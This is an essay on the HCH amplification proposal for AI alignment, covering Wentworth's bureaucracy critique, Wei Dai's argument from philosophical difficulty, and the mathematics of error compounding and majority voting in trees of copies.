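Wentworth thinks there is plenty of evidence on how well people split up thinking. He calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and suspects that it appeals mostly to people who have never worked at a company with more than a dozen employees. He labelled his post one of a series of uncharitable rants that gave his intuitions rather than his considered view. When a reader objected that such rants are one-sided and probably somewhat mistaken, he agreed but still thought them worth writing.

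Wentworth argues that organisations fail mainly because coordination and good interfaces are scarce. Coordination means getting the right information and decisions to the people who need them. A good interface is a boundary that lets people on one side work without knowing much about the other. He calls natural language a leaky interface, and most versions of the tree rely on it alone. Defenders of the tree often say that real bureaucracies fail because the people in them play politics, whereas everyone in the tree is trying to help. Wentworth replies that most bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help too.

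Wentworth gives the example of a business owner who knows roughly what she wants in a contract but not the law, working with a lawyer who knows only the law. He expects that an owner who was also a contract lawyer would usually write a much better contract than the pair. He says he has seen the same thing with product designers who can't code, and with mortgage customers who rely on a well-meaning salesman. People have had centuries and a strong financial motive to solve this problem, yet he knows of no good general solution.

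Two copies of Hugh have more in common than an owner and a lawyer, because they share an education and a vocabulary. But the other copy doesn't know what the copy at the top knows about the case. When the family asked about running costs without naming the car, they made the same kind of mistake as an owner who forgets to tell her lawyer something important. Wentworth also compares the owner and lawyer with one person who has both kinds of knowledge. If the question is whether two people do better than one, the comparison should be with the owner writing the contract alone, and she would probably do worse than the pair.

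An engineer who commented on the post agreed that ten people can design a more complex device than one can, but said that on the teams he knew, all ten had to keep explaining things to each other until their understanding overlapped heavily. A laser problem might be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, and a chip problem might disappear once someone realised what the customer actually needed. He had ended up checking specifications for lasers and chips, although he wasn't the best person for either, because one person had to understand so many parts of the project together. He was sure such a project would collapse if the ten people were replaced by a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

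His example is harder for the tree than the lawyer's because it involves more than passing on information. The person who gets the laser question doesn't know that the algorithm matters, so she can't ask about it, and the person who wrote the question didn't know either. Strong HCH lets them talk, but they would still need to know whom to ask. *The Plan* (2023), in which Wentworth set out his research programme, retells a conversation on this point. One speaker says that a large group can do big things only by dividing the problem into parts with few connections between them, so that teams rarely have to consult one another. The other replies that this sounds great if you already have a good way to divide it.

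Another commenter objected that companies achieve things that individuals can't, and that start-ups with more employees tend to sell for more money. Wentworth answered that a hundred people can always match what one person does in a month by letting one of them do the job, so the question is whether they can match it when each does only a small part. He also thought that success leads to hiring more often than hiring leads to success, and recalled that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars.

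Wentworth accepts that some problems split well, giving assembly lines and competitive markets as examples, and he is more optimistic about maths than about anything that touches the real world. But he claims that a plan to solve AI alignment this way requires almost every subproblem to split, at every level, and that a single one that doesn't can ruin the result. This standard may be stricter than the tree needs in general, because a group that gets stuck on one way of dividing a problem can try another, and Christiano claimed only that the answers would be good enough.

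### Would copies do better?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about alignment for many years, is sceptical of HCH but thought Wentworth too confident. He pointed out that real organisations consist of people with different interests and have to economise on people because they are expensive, whereas everyone in the tree has the same values and extra workers are free. Economic theories of why firms exist and why markets waste resources usually assume that people's interests differ. He argued that without this assumption, most of the inefficiency in the theories goes away and it becomes hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist. If the theories are right, a bureaucracy of copies would lack the main cause of failure in ordinary bureaucracies.

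Wentworth had studied the same theories and reached a different conclusion. He thought the hard part was credit assignment, which means working out whose contribution made the result better or worse. Economists treat this as a problem of incentives, but he thought the missing information mattered at least as much. A factory manager, for instance, learns from prices which materials are scarce, and she would need to know that even if everyone in the economy wanted the same thing.

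A third commenter supported him with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The residents trusted one another to be honest about their exposure to the virus, but still spent hours every week negotiating rules. Then they agreed that everyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on, and most of the negotiating stopped. Even among friends with similar goals, finding out how much an action harms somebody else takes a lot of work.

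Wei Dai accepted this, but replied that work that is only laborious shouldn't be a problem for a tree with unlimited free labour. He asked why shared values and free labour together still wouldn't be enough. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups with about twenty people, most of whom seemed to share a goal and weren't trying to take credit for others' work, and there were still plenty of coordination problems. He added that people hide evidence against their own answers partly out of habit, which their copies would share. He also expected persuasive falsehoods to spread upwards in a large tree, even if everyone meant well.

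The start-ups are Wentworth's best evidence, because they come close to removing the cause that Wei Dai had blamed. But their labour isn't free, and no start-up can put a thousand people to work on improving one message between two engineers. So the companies support his premise that coordination is hard even among people who want the same thing, but not his conclusion that this would defeat a tree with free labour. Perhaps his best answer was to a commenter who suggested spending 99 per cent of the tree's effort on organisation and training. Wentworth replied that the tree would have to do that work too, and that it looked about as hard as alignment itself.

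### The argument from size

Rohin Shah, then working on alignment at DeepMind, gave similar reasons for hope and added two more. First, every node is the same model, so an elaborate way of working together has to be designed only once, whereas a company has to train each new employee to follow it. Second, the tree is vastly larger than any human organisation. If each agent can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of Amplification and Distillation approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰. Shah said this scale was one reason not to rely too heavily on intuitions such as the one about Ramanujan.

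Wentworth accepted the first of these points. If shared protocols would make the tree work, he said, the proposals should make them much more central, and researchers should be testing them on people now. He rejected the second because the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse with size. Bureaucracies might improve at enormous sizes, but one could say that about any idea that fails at ordinary sizes.

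Shah then said that his argument from size requires each increase in a group's size to help. If copies of a woman called Alice have fifteen minutes each, a small group of them must do at least slightly better than one Alice, a medium-sized group slightly better than a small one, and a large group slightly better than a medium-sized one. Otherwise, a hundred doublings are no reason for optimism. He expected each increase to help, partly because small teams in the real world usually do better than individuals. He also thought a group of copies of himself, with time to practise a way of working together, would do much better than he could alone.

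Wentworth imagined a group of copies of himself, or "Johns", and thought they would be fine too, "mainly because they just don't end up using very many Johns". He expected a small team of them to do far better than he does. He was more hopeful about a society of copies with small teams, forums, prizes and, above all, a way to run experiments, but he thought HCH was a terrible way to organise them. He also warned that most people probably believe a bureaucracy made up of copies of themselves would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are probably wrong.

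Both men therefore expect the first few copies to help. They disagree about whether the gains continue once the group is too large for its members to keep explaining things to one another, and Wentworth's evidence from companies is strongest for groups of that size. But nobody has run a large company of identical people who follow a system designed for them, so his evidence doesn't settle the matter either.

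## The case from philosophical difficulty

Even if a tree of people is bad at inventing algorithms or designing lasers, someone can eventually test what it produces. Wei Dai is more worried about questions that have no test. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, restated an argument he had been making for years, by his own account without much success. Applied to the tree, it comes down to three claims:

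1. A good long-term future depends on getting the right answers to many hard philosophical questions.
2. People have no method for answering these questions that they can write down, and no way to check an answer once they have one.
3. A system built from human judgment may therefore be confidently wrong, and nothing will reveal it.

Dai's original argument covers AI in general. He first saw only three ways for AI to go well with respect to philosophy. People could solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program in the answers. They could solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and why it works, and program that in. Or AI could learn philosophy from humans or consult simulated ones, as the tree would. He later added two suggestions from other people. Humanity could halt technology and spend thousands or millions of years thinking, or AIs could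 stay under the control of users who care enough about philosophy to get it right eventually. He thought each route would probably go wrong somewhere, because companies compete, governments coordinate badly, and people's values are easy to corrupt.

A commenter called Shmi said that such lists usually show only a lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had listed the ways he and others could think of, and that the fact that they had found only difficult ones after years was some evidence that the problem is hard. Shmi agreed, but suspected that people could make adequate progress without resolving every philosophical difficulty. As an example, Shmi said that Soviet physicists rejected an approach for years because of a mathematical flaw, yet that approach produced quantum electrodynamics, which is the most precise theory in physics and still has the flaw.

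### How good the answers have to be

Saunders made the same point about Dai's first claim. He suggested that solving philosophical problems well enough for "a pretty good future" might be fairly easy, even if solving them well enough for the best possible future is very hard. Dai accepted that there was a significant chance of this. For example, some of the questions that worry him are about whether our actions could affect other, much larger universes. If they can't, we lose nothing by never working out how they should. But he didn't think people trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe should count on being lucky.

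Saunders then agreed that the argument was a reason to put more effort into philosophy, because a lot of value is at stake. He did not think it showed that a pretty good future requires great progress in philosophy. Dai replied that people also need philosophy to protect their values from manipulation, and that he saw few other ways to protect them.

Saunders's distinction helps Christiano, who claimed only that the tree's answers would be good enough. A tree that never finds the best theory of ethics could still avoid terrible mistakes. But it would have to recognise which mistakes are terrible, and some of those judgments are philosophical. One of Dai's examples is whether insects matter morally. If they do, a civilisation that ignores them might be doing enormous harm while everyone in it thinks things are going well.

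### Questions with no last round

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. He thinks it may be able to solve any kind of problem, but only very slowly. A proof settles a dispute in maths, perhaps after a couple more rounds of finding and fixing flaws, but the answer to a philosophical question may remain uncertain however many rounds of argument there are.

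He compares philosophy to a kind of computer Jürgen Schmidhuber described, which can keep revising its answer. It solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is right. For example, to determine whether a certain program ever finishes running, the machine outputs "no", runs the program, and changes its answer to "yes" if the program finishes. The machine always ends up with the right answer, but someone who reads "no" can't tell whether that answer will change.

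A tree has to stop at some depth and report its current answer. For the chess question, a rule against endless repetition limits how deep the tree needs to go. For a philosophical question, nobody knows whether there is a limit or what it would be. Suppose the people in the tree accept an argument until someone finds a good objection to it. Each extra level may then turn up a flaw in the last objection, so the answer can flip back and forth as the contrarian's did. The answer may eventually settle, but no one in the tree would know that it had.

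Dai has more recently pointed out that the number of arguments and counterarguments grows exponentially. If every argument attracts three objections, the twentieth round contains about 3.5 billion. The tree has plenty of labour to handle them, but someone must also choose which arguments to pursue and decide which are good. Dai notes that philosophers who have read the same literature on a problem often reach very different conclusions. Copies of a single person would probably disagree much less, but their agreement could be misleading. If Hugh finds one side of a debate convincing, most of his copies will too, and the tree may seem to have settled a question that divides everyone else.

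### What a node lacks

Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: people propose ideas and arguments, they evaluate them, and in the process the way they propose and evaluate later ones changes. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he uses this division to explain why a model trained on philosophers' work might not learn to reason as they do. There are too few examples of people coming up with new arguments, and philosophers' writing doesn't record how their own reasoning changes.

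That third part is also hard for the tree. Someone who spends ten years on ethics comes to find some arguments suspicious and others promising, often before she can say why. A copy in the tree has an hour, and the next copy starts with the same instincts. Copies can leave each other notes, but conclusions are easier to pass on this way than judgment. Dai thinks that even with a lifetime, a person working alone has little chance of reaching justified confidence about many philosophical problems, and humanity has worked on some for thousands of years without a final answer. People also learn philosophy from one another. In recent comments, Dai says that most people lack both the raw ability to reflect well on their values and "a reasonable philosophical tradition" to do it in.

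If the tree's designers put an experienced philosopher at every node, her copies would start with her training but wouldn't have the colleagues who disagreed with her and taught her to doubt her first thoughts. They might also handle new questions badly. Shah, discussing the 2019 post with Dai, thought the underlying problem was that people don't generalise well to unfamiliar situations, especially on moral questions. Dai thinks people can sometimes notice that a question is strange and feel confused instead of answering from habit. In his view, philosophy is how they then work towards a principled answer, but it is slow, and a person at a node has little time.

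A large enough tree with pointers can carry out any computation, but only if someone has worked out the small steps. Nobody has done this for philosophy. If no copy can tell a deep argument from a clever one, and nobody can break that ability into simpler ones, adding more copies may not help.

### One question, taken apart

Suppose a foundation can save 1,000 lives for certain, or it can spend the same money on a project with one chance in a trillion of saving 10¹⁸ future lives. On average the project saves a million lives, a thousand times as many as the safe option. The figures are invented, but philosophers do disagree about how to weigh very small chances of very large value. The top node might divide the question like this:

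| Node | The question it sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| A | "What is the chance that the project works?" | "About one in a trillion, but it could be a thousand times lower." |
| B | "How many lives would it save if it worked?" | "About 10¹⁸." |
| C | "How many lives is that on average?" | "A million, or only 1,000 if the chance is a thousand times lower." |
| D | "Should we go by the average when the chance is this small?" | ? |

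The people at A, B and C make ordinary estimates and do sums, as in the example of the family's car. The person at D has a harder job. She can ask one copy for the best argument for going by the average and another for the best argument against. Then she has to ask which argument is better, and that is nearly the question she started with.

She might try smaller steps, starting with a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and a 99 per cent chance of saving 2,000. Most people would take the 99 per cent chance. Each further swap lowers the chance by one per cent of its current value and doubles the number of people saved. After about 2,750 swaps, the chance is down to one in a trillion. She can offer each swap to a different copy, and each copy will probably accept. If the choices carry over from one step to the next, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving lives can be worth more than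 saving 1,000 people for certain, provided the number who might be saved is large enough.

But suppose she also asks a copy, "Would you let 1,000 people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of others?" He says no. She then has to give up one of the swaps, the assumption that the choices carry over, or her copy's direct answer. The 2,750 copies can't tell her which, because each saw only one swap, and it looked reasonable. The tree would have favoured the long shot if she had asked only about the swaps, and the safe option if she had asked only the direct question, and the report to the top could have sounded confident either way.

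It's also hard to say who made a mistake. Measuring the Node error rate requires telling right answers from wrong ones, and there is no agreed answer to D's question to compare her reply with.

The tree has still done something useful by finding that, if the lower estimate of the chance is right, the two options save the same number of lives on average. In that case, the foundation might reasonably prefer the safe option without answering D's question. A copy might also suggest a way out of the conflict, for instance that extra lives add less value when there are already very many, but someone would have to judge whether that is an insight or an excuse to avoid the conflict.

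### Compared with people who have no tree

Many of these difficulties also affect people who don't use the tree. Foundations already have to weigh small chances, and they have no agreed method either. When Dai raised the risks of relying on users to get philosophy right, Shah replied that these risks seemed independent of AI. He said an AI could help someone who doesn't know how to be cautious work it out, and he didn't see why that would be more dangerous than her trying alone.

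In the later discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai agreed that he would be quite concerned even in a world without AI, but he thought moral and philosophical progress would then have a better chance of keeping up with technology. People can push AI hard in science without going too far wrong because they can check ideas against experiments, but they have no equivalent check in philosophy. If AI speeds up science much more than philosophy, people may have to make decisions they don't yet understand. Shah was more hopeful. He thought that over the past few centuries, philosophical progress had improved the world faster than technology had led people's values astray. He admitted that this wasn't a very good argument, because people whose values had gone wrong wouldn't notice.

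Comparing the tree with unaided people seems fair as long as people treat its answers as they would treat anyone else's. A foundation that reads a philosopher's paper about small probabilities can read a reply to it the next year. But if people treat the tree's answer as the product of three million years of thought, they may stop looking for replies.

### Putting the questions off

People could also avoid relying on the tree for philosophy. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, told Dai that his vague plan was to defer all philosophically confusing questions to a long period of reflection and use AI to keep humanity's options open until then. Another commenter on the 2019 post proposed that people never take irreversible actions based on a philosophical answer. This would delay some enormous benefits but avoid some enormous mistakes.

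Christiano took a similar view in an exchange with Dai. He rejected the idea that people must settle many philosophical questions before they build advanced AI. He tentatively thought that philosophical mistakes would do only modest harm over the next century's worth of thinking, though he acknowledged that AI might speed up technology more than philosophy. He was more confident that metaphilosophy and control of AI were separate problems, and that the problem of metaphilosophy shouldn't discourage him from working on control. Dai said he didn't want to discourage him and knew of no more productive approach for Christiano to work on.

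Dai mainly doubts whether people's values would survive the wait. Dai pointed out that an AI in a fast-moving world may need to ask its user about many unfamiliar things, and that the questions could corrupt her values. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back dangerous questions until it had helped her develop a theory of how values get corrupted. This might work if she can recognise a good theory, but that requires some of the philosophical skill she was hoping to do without for now. Some questions also can't wait. If the foundation postpones its decision about the risky project, the people it could have saved for certain may die.

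### Studying the method instead

Perhaps the tree should work on metaphilosophy first. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai observes that people have often used philosophy to find a method first. They worked out how to do science instead of settling scientific questions one at a time, and science then answered those questions much faster. He would like people to understand philosophy at least as well as they understand maths or science. Then they could tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one, and the person at D might have a procedure to follow.

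Shah asked why people couldn't build an AI that stays under their control and then work on metaphilosophy with it. Dai replied that metaphilosophy is a philosophical problem too, so if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, the AI probably won't be much help with it either. Shah answered that if Dai meant only that metaphilosophy is hard, that was no reason to work on it now rather than later. If Dai meant that AI won't be able to help unless people start now, Shah saw no argument for that claim.

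A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* asked why metaphilosophy should be any easier than philosophy, since it is the more general problem. The commenter argued that nobody would expect much from someone who couldn't understand maths and decided to work on its foundations instead. Another commenter thought people would first have to solve many ordinary philosophical problems. They might then notice that a few techniques had solved most of them, and find reasons to trust those techniques on new problems. Dai thought a general problem could still be easier than a particular one. For example, someone who programs an AI with a good decision theory can have it solve a complicated decision problem that the programmer barely understands.

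A tree could attempt the search for common techniques. Millions of copies could each take a philosophical problem that people consider solved and pass up a description of how they solved it for comparison. It would be harder to tell whether the search had worked. One commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking whether they agreed with each other and with people reasoning in protected conditions. The commenter thought something like HCH was a good candidate for those conditions, though it might still have flaws. The models would count as agreeing if each judged the others' answers acceptable and not disastrous. Dai thought this could work but was risky, because the models might all fail on a class of problems that nobody yet knew existed. He preferred to imagine some of the best AI researchers and philosophers in a safe place, free to delegate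 whatever they liked and with no time pressure. A tree's members can delegate too, but they work under time pressure.

Even setting the task would be difficult. A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) complained that the term "metaphilosophy" is so broad that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up doing it. A top node that asked its copies to solve metaphilosophy would probably get many different interpretations of the question.

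### Philosophy as one science among others

Dai's argument is much weaker if philosophy doesn't need a special ability. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural science, and that its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from one another. If he is right, a tree that can do maths and theoretical physics should be able to do philosophy too, though somewhat more slowly.

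Shah took a related view of AI in the discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He expected AI systems to have roughly the same mix of abilities as humans, because they would develop in a similar way. He added that they would have plenty of philosophical writing to learn from. Dai replied that there is far more scientific writing, and that scientists can check their work against the world. He granted that humans had developed philosophical ability for reasons nobody understands, so AI might too. But he asked how people would know, without understanding philosophy, whether an AI was helping them or leading them astray. Shah agreed that this was a strong argument. More recently, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog called the lack of ways to verify answers the biggest part of the challenge, but also gave reasons to think AI could do good philosophy.

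A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* gave an example in the tree's favor. For about 2,300 years, by the commenter's count, philosophers agreed that knowledge is justified true belief. Then Edmund Gettier thought of cases in which someone has a justified true belief but doesn't seem to know. For example, if you look at a stopped clock that reads three o'clock, and it happens to be three, you have a good reason to believe it's three and you're right, but most people would say you don't know it.

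Anyone can follow that example in a minute, so a person at a node could check it. A tree could also set a billion copies to look for counterexamples to every popular theory, which is far more effort than philosophers have ever made, and it would probably expose many wrong answers. But people can expose a wrong answer without finding the right one, and philosophers still disagree about what knowledge is. Counterexamples also work only if people react to them the same way. Almost everyone agrees about the clock, but not about whether to let 1,000 people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance.

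### What Dai has changed

In a recent interview on the podcast of Forethought, a research group, Dai and the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. They also discussed whether philosophers need to converge for the future to go well, or whether good institutions would be enough. In his online comments, Dai still considers it "enormously risky" to go through the transition to advanced AI without either solving metaphilosophy or making AIs that can reach correct philosophical conclusions on their own, even if the AIs accept correction from people. He thinks that getting past people's disagreements about which arguments are better may require a method of reflection so convincing that everyone accepts it.

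He also now believes that humans are terrible at strategy as well as philosophy, and that if nobody can pause AI, good strategic advice from AIs may matter more than good philosophy. He is also less sure than he was that AI will help science more than philosophy. Scientists have to wait for experiments, while philosophers mostly don't, so AI might speed up philosophy more. He isn't sure what follows from this, and he still worries that AIs could slow philosophy down by producing bad but convincing arguments.

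That possibility matters because the tree can add thinking but not experiments. If Dai's new thought is right, philosophy is one of the subjects where a billion extra thinkers would be least held back by having no laboratory. They would still need some way to tell when their thinking had gone wrong. Dai no longer recommends that most philosophers work on these problems directly, because doing so is very hard. He would rather they explain the problems to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public, many of whom don't yet realize the problems exist.

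## When errors compound and when checking removes them

Philosophical questions are hard for the tree because nobody can easily tell when an answer is wrong. In an easier case, every question has a right answer, people make mistakes at random, and one copy's mistake doesn't make another copy's more likely. We can then calculate whether mistakes build up. The trees below are illustrations, with simple error rates to keep the sums short.

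### No correction

Suppose the Node error rate is 1 per cent, every node asks ten subquestions, and a mistake anywhere spoils the top answer. A tree with three levels has 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 nodes. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹¹¹, or about 33 per cent. A fourth level brings the tree to 1,111 nodes and lowers that chance to 0.99¹¹¹¹, or about one in 70,000. The larger tree contains about eleven mistakes on average. For it to have a 90 per cent chance of containing no mistakes, each person could be wrong only about once in 10,500 questions.

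These figures are a worst case, because many mistakes do no harm, such as a slightly high estimate of the old car's repair costs. They fit a long calculation better, since each step uses the exact result of the steps below it.

### Counting votes perfectly

Now suppose three copies answer each question separately, and a computer passes up whatever at least two of them said. This is simpler than Christiano's scheme, in which the copies talk before they vote. If each copy is wrong with probability x, at least two of the three are wrong with probability

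3x²(1 − x) + x³ = 3x² − 2x³.

For x = 1 per cent, this comes to 0.03 per cent. That is low enough for a tree of 1,111 nodes, which is now free of error 72 per cent of the time, but not for one of 11,111 nodes, which is free of error only 4 per cent of the time. Five copies per node raise the larger tree's figure to 90 per cent. The last column below is for the tree of 1.1 billion people that cousin_it asked Christiano about.

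| Copies per node | Majority is wrong | 1,111 nodes all right | 11,111 nodes all right | 1.1 billion nodes all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 70,000 | almost never | almost never |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 72% | 4% | almost never |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | almost never |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 61% |
| 13 | 1 in 61 billion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

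The tree in the last column is 100,000 times as large as the one before it, but it needs only 13 copies per node instead of five. Each extra level multiplies the number of nodes by ten. At this error rate, adding two copies per node more than makes up for that, because it divides the chance of a wrong majority by at least 25.

The general rule comes from a bound that Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, derives for majority votes. With 2n + 1 copies, the majority is wrong with probability at most [4x(1 − x)]ⁿ. In a tree of N nodes, the chance of at least one wrong majority is at most N times that. To keep it below some small number δ, it is enough that

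n ≥ log(N/δ) / log(1/[4x(1 − x)]).

The size of the tree, N, appears only inside a logarithm, so multiplying N by ten adds the same number of copies per node each time. That number depends heavily on x, the chance that a copy is wrong. For the tree of 1.1 billion nodes and δ = 10 per cent, the bound is 17 copies per node if each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, 105 at 20 per cent, and about 116,000 at 49 per cent. If copies are wrong more than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

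### When the count can go wrong too

A computer can count votes when the answers are numbers or yes or no. If the answers are paragraphs, a person has to decide which ones agree, and may make a mistake. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures 1952, published 1956) works out what happens when the part that counts the votes is unreliable too. He had machines and brains in mind.

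His basic component has three inputs, each carrying a yes or a no, and its output is whatever at least two of them carry. With probability ε the component fails and its output is the opposite. Suppose each input is wrong with probability x, independently of the others. The output is wrong if most of the inputs are wrong and the component works, or if most of the inputs are right and the component fails. The new error rate is therefore

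x′ = (1 − ε)(3x² − 2x³) + ε(1 − 3x² + 2x³) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³).

In a tree of people, x is the chance that a copy's answer is wrong, and ε is the chance that someone who reads three answers reports the wrong one. Three such readers, each with their own three copies, can report to a fourth, and so on. The table shows the effect of repeated rounds if x starts at 20 per cent.

| Reader's error rate ε | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | Eventually |
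|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.2% | 4.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 18.3% | 17.1% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| 20% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 37.2% | 50% |

The error rate stops changing when x′ = x. This always happens at x = ½, where the answer is no better than a coin toss. Dividing out that solution leaves a quadratic equation, whose solutions are

x = ½(1 ± √[(1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)]).

If ε is below one sixth, the error rate converges to the smaller solution from any starting rate below one half. For small ε, that solution is about ε + 3ε². If ε is one sixth or more, the error rate approaches one half, however low it was at the start. The final error rate can't be lower than ε in either case, because a single component makes the last report.

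### Combining answers as well as preserving them

Repeated voting can only preserve an answer to a single question. A tree also has to combine answers to different questions, and a vote among those would be meaningless. When a component combines three inputs that are each wrong with probability η, von Neumann could guarantee only that its output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3η. He therefore followed each combining step with a vote among three copies of the result before anything else used it.

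Let ε be the rate at which each component fails, η the error rate before the vote and f(η) the error rate after it. Errors stay under control as long as ε + 3f(η) ≤ η. This is possible only if ε is below 0.73 per cent, a far stricter limit than one sixth. To get a final error rate of 2 per cent, each component may fail at most 0.41 per cent of the time. With ten inputs instead of three, the same inequality requires ε to be below about 0.08 per cent, or one mistake in 1,300 questions.

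Von Neumann noted that 0.73 per cent isn't a fundamental limit, because designers can add more rounds of voting between the other steps. But he still thought his construction impractical. Each further step in the original calculation roughly triples the number of components, so a chain of ten steps needs about 59,000.

Von Neumann had another method, called multiplexing, that avoids depending on the last component. Each message travels on a bundle of many lines and counts as a yes if nearly all of them carry a yes. In a tree, a hundred copies could answer a question and pass all hundred answers up. A hundred copies at the next stage would each read three of the answers, picked at random, and report the majority. If 20 of the original answers are wrong, about 10 will be wrong after one round and three after the next, as long as the readers make no mistakes of their own. The answers are picked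 at random because von Neumann's formula applies only if the errors in each group of three are independent. With enough lines and reliable enough components, he could make the final error rate as low as he liked, since only many simultaneous failures can change the message.

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, whose advice had helped prompt von Neumann's work, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because he could get acceptable reliability only by assuming better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

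### Whether a better arrangement could beat one sixth

One sixth is the limit for a particular way of voting. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that no other arrangement has a higher limit if the components form a tree, have three inputs each and fail independently.

Their argument starts from the number of facts an answer depends on. At most 3ᴸ⁻¹ inputs fit within the last L − 1 layers of the tree, so if the answer depends on more facts than that, at least one must pass through L or more components on the way to the top. Hajek and Weller showed that when ε is at least one sixth, no choice of components preserves a yes-or-no fact better than repeated majority votes, and the result of those votes approaches a coin toss as they are repeated. So for any target error rate below one half for the final answer, some questions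 depend on too many facts for such a tree to meet it.

They also proved that when ε, the rate at which each component fails, is below one sixth, then for any yes-or-no function, some tree can compute it with an error rate below a fixed level less than one half. This proof assumes that every component fails exactly as often as the designer thinks. If ε is only an upper limit on the failure rate, as it would be with people, the proven safe range ended at about 8.4 per cent.

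Groups of other sizes have different limits. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for trees whose components have any odd number of inputs k:

½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / [k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)],

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. For three inputs this is one sixth. For five it is about 23 per cent and for seven about 27 per cent, and it approaches one half as k grows. Even numbers are harder, because a vote can tie. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found a limit of about 8.9 per cent for one kind of two-input component. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, then proved that no mixture of two-input components does better in a tree.

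In strong HCH the people share a memory, so several of them can use the same answer. Their network is then no longer a tree, and the error rate at which it fails is less certain. *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (2024) goes through a proof that networks of k-input components fail once the error rate ε reaches ½ − 1/(2√k), which is about 21 per cent for three inputs. Three-input trees already fail at one sixth, and the proof doesn't settle whether other three-input networks fail between one sixth and 21 per cent.

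None of these percentages is a limit on people, because a person can read a page of reasoning, notice that it makes no sense and ask again, while a component only receives a yes or a no. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) extends the theory to answers with more than two possible values, and still alternates steps that compute with steps that correct. The theorems do suggest that a tree of people might also have a sharp threshold in error rate, below which a larger tree only needs more copies and above which extra copies don't help.

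### When the parent checks the answers

In the tree described so far, nobody checks whether an answer is plausible. A parent (the node that asked the subquestions) can often tell. She may see that a repair bill is ten times too high, reject it and ask another copy.

Suppose each answer depends on b subanswers, and the parent catches a wrong one with probability d and gets a right one in its place. Let s be her own error rate and e the expected number of errors that reach her in each subanswer. The expected number in her own answer is then

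e′ = s + b(1 − d)e.

Her answer is wrong with probability at most e′. If she catches no errors, d is zero and errors grow about b-fold at each level, the tenfold growth that worried Christiano. Errors keep growing if b(1 − d) is above 1, but if it is below 1, they level off at s/[1 − b(1 − d)] however deep the tree is.

Take ten subanswers and an error rate of 1 per cent for each person's own work:

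- If parents catch 95 per cent of wrong subanswers, b(1 − d) is 0.5. The expected errors per answer go from 1 per cent at the bottom to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 per cent on the next three levels, and settle at 2 per cent, or 2s.
- If parents catch 85 per cent, b(1 − d) is 1.5, so the errors that come up from below grow by half at each level. The figures are 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.1 per cent, and the top of a ten-level tree has more than one expected error. Some of these fall in the same answer, so the top answer is wrong about 45 per cent of the time.

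Missing three mistakes in twenty instead of one can therefore make errors compound as the tree gets deeper. Giving each person fewer subanswers to combine also helps. To stop errors from compounding, a parent with b subanswers has to catch more than 1 − 1/b of the wrong ones, which is 90 per cent for ten subanswers but 50 per cent for two. A tree that splits every question in two needs eleven levels to reach about a thousand questions at the bottom, while one that splits every question in ten needs four. If parents catch 85 per cent of wrong subanswers, the narrow tree still has a lower expected error rate at the top, about 1.4 per cent compared with 8.1 per cent. This assumes that people can split every question in two as cleanly as in ten, which Wentworth would doubt.

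Voting can also make checking more effective. Suppose three copies of each parent work separately and vote. If all three miss the same wrong subanswers, the vote only lowers s from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent. Errors still grow by half at each level, so the tree gains only about nine levels before it is as unreliable as it was without voting. But if each copy independently catches 85 per cent of wrong subanswers, at least two of the three miss the same one only about 6 per cent of the time. Then b(1 − d) falls from 1.5 to 0.6, and errors level off. Voting may therefore catch mistakes that readers miss because they are tired, but not those they miss because none of them has heard of Pell's equation.

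The formula also assumes that the parent never rejects a right answer. If she is suspicious of everything, d will be high, but she may spend her whole hour asking for answers again.

### Stopping when two agree

Tripling the work is wasteful when most answers are right. Two copies can answer first, with a third answering only if they disagree. On a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a three-way majority vote. If each copy is right 99 per cent of the time, the first two agree 98 per cent of the time, so each question takes about 2.02 answers on average instead of three.

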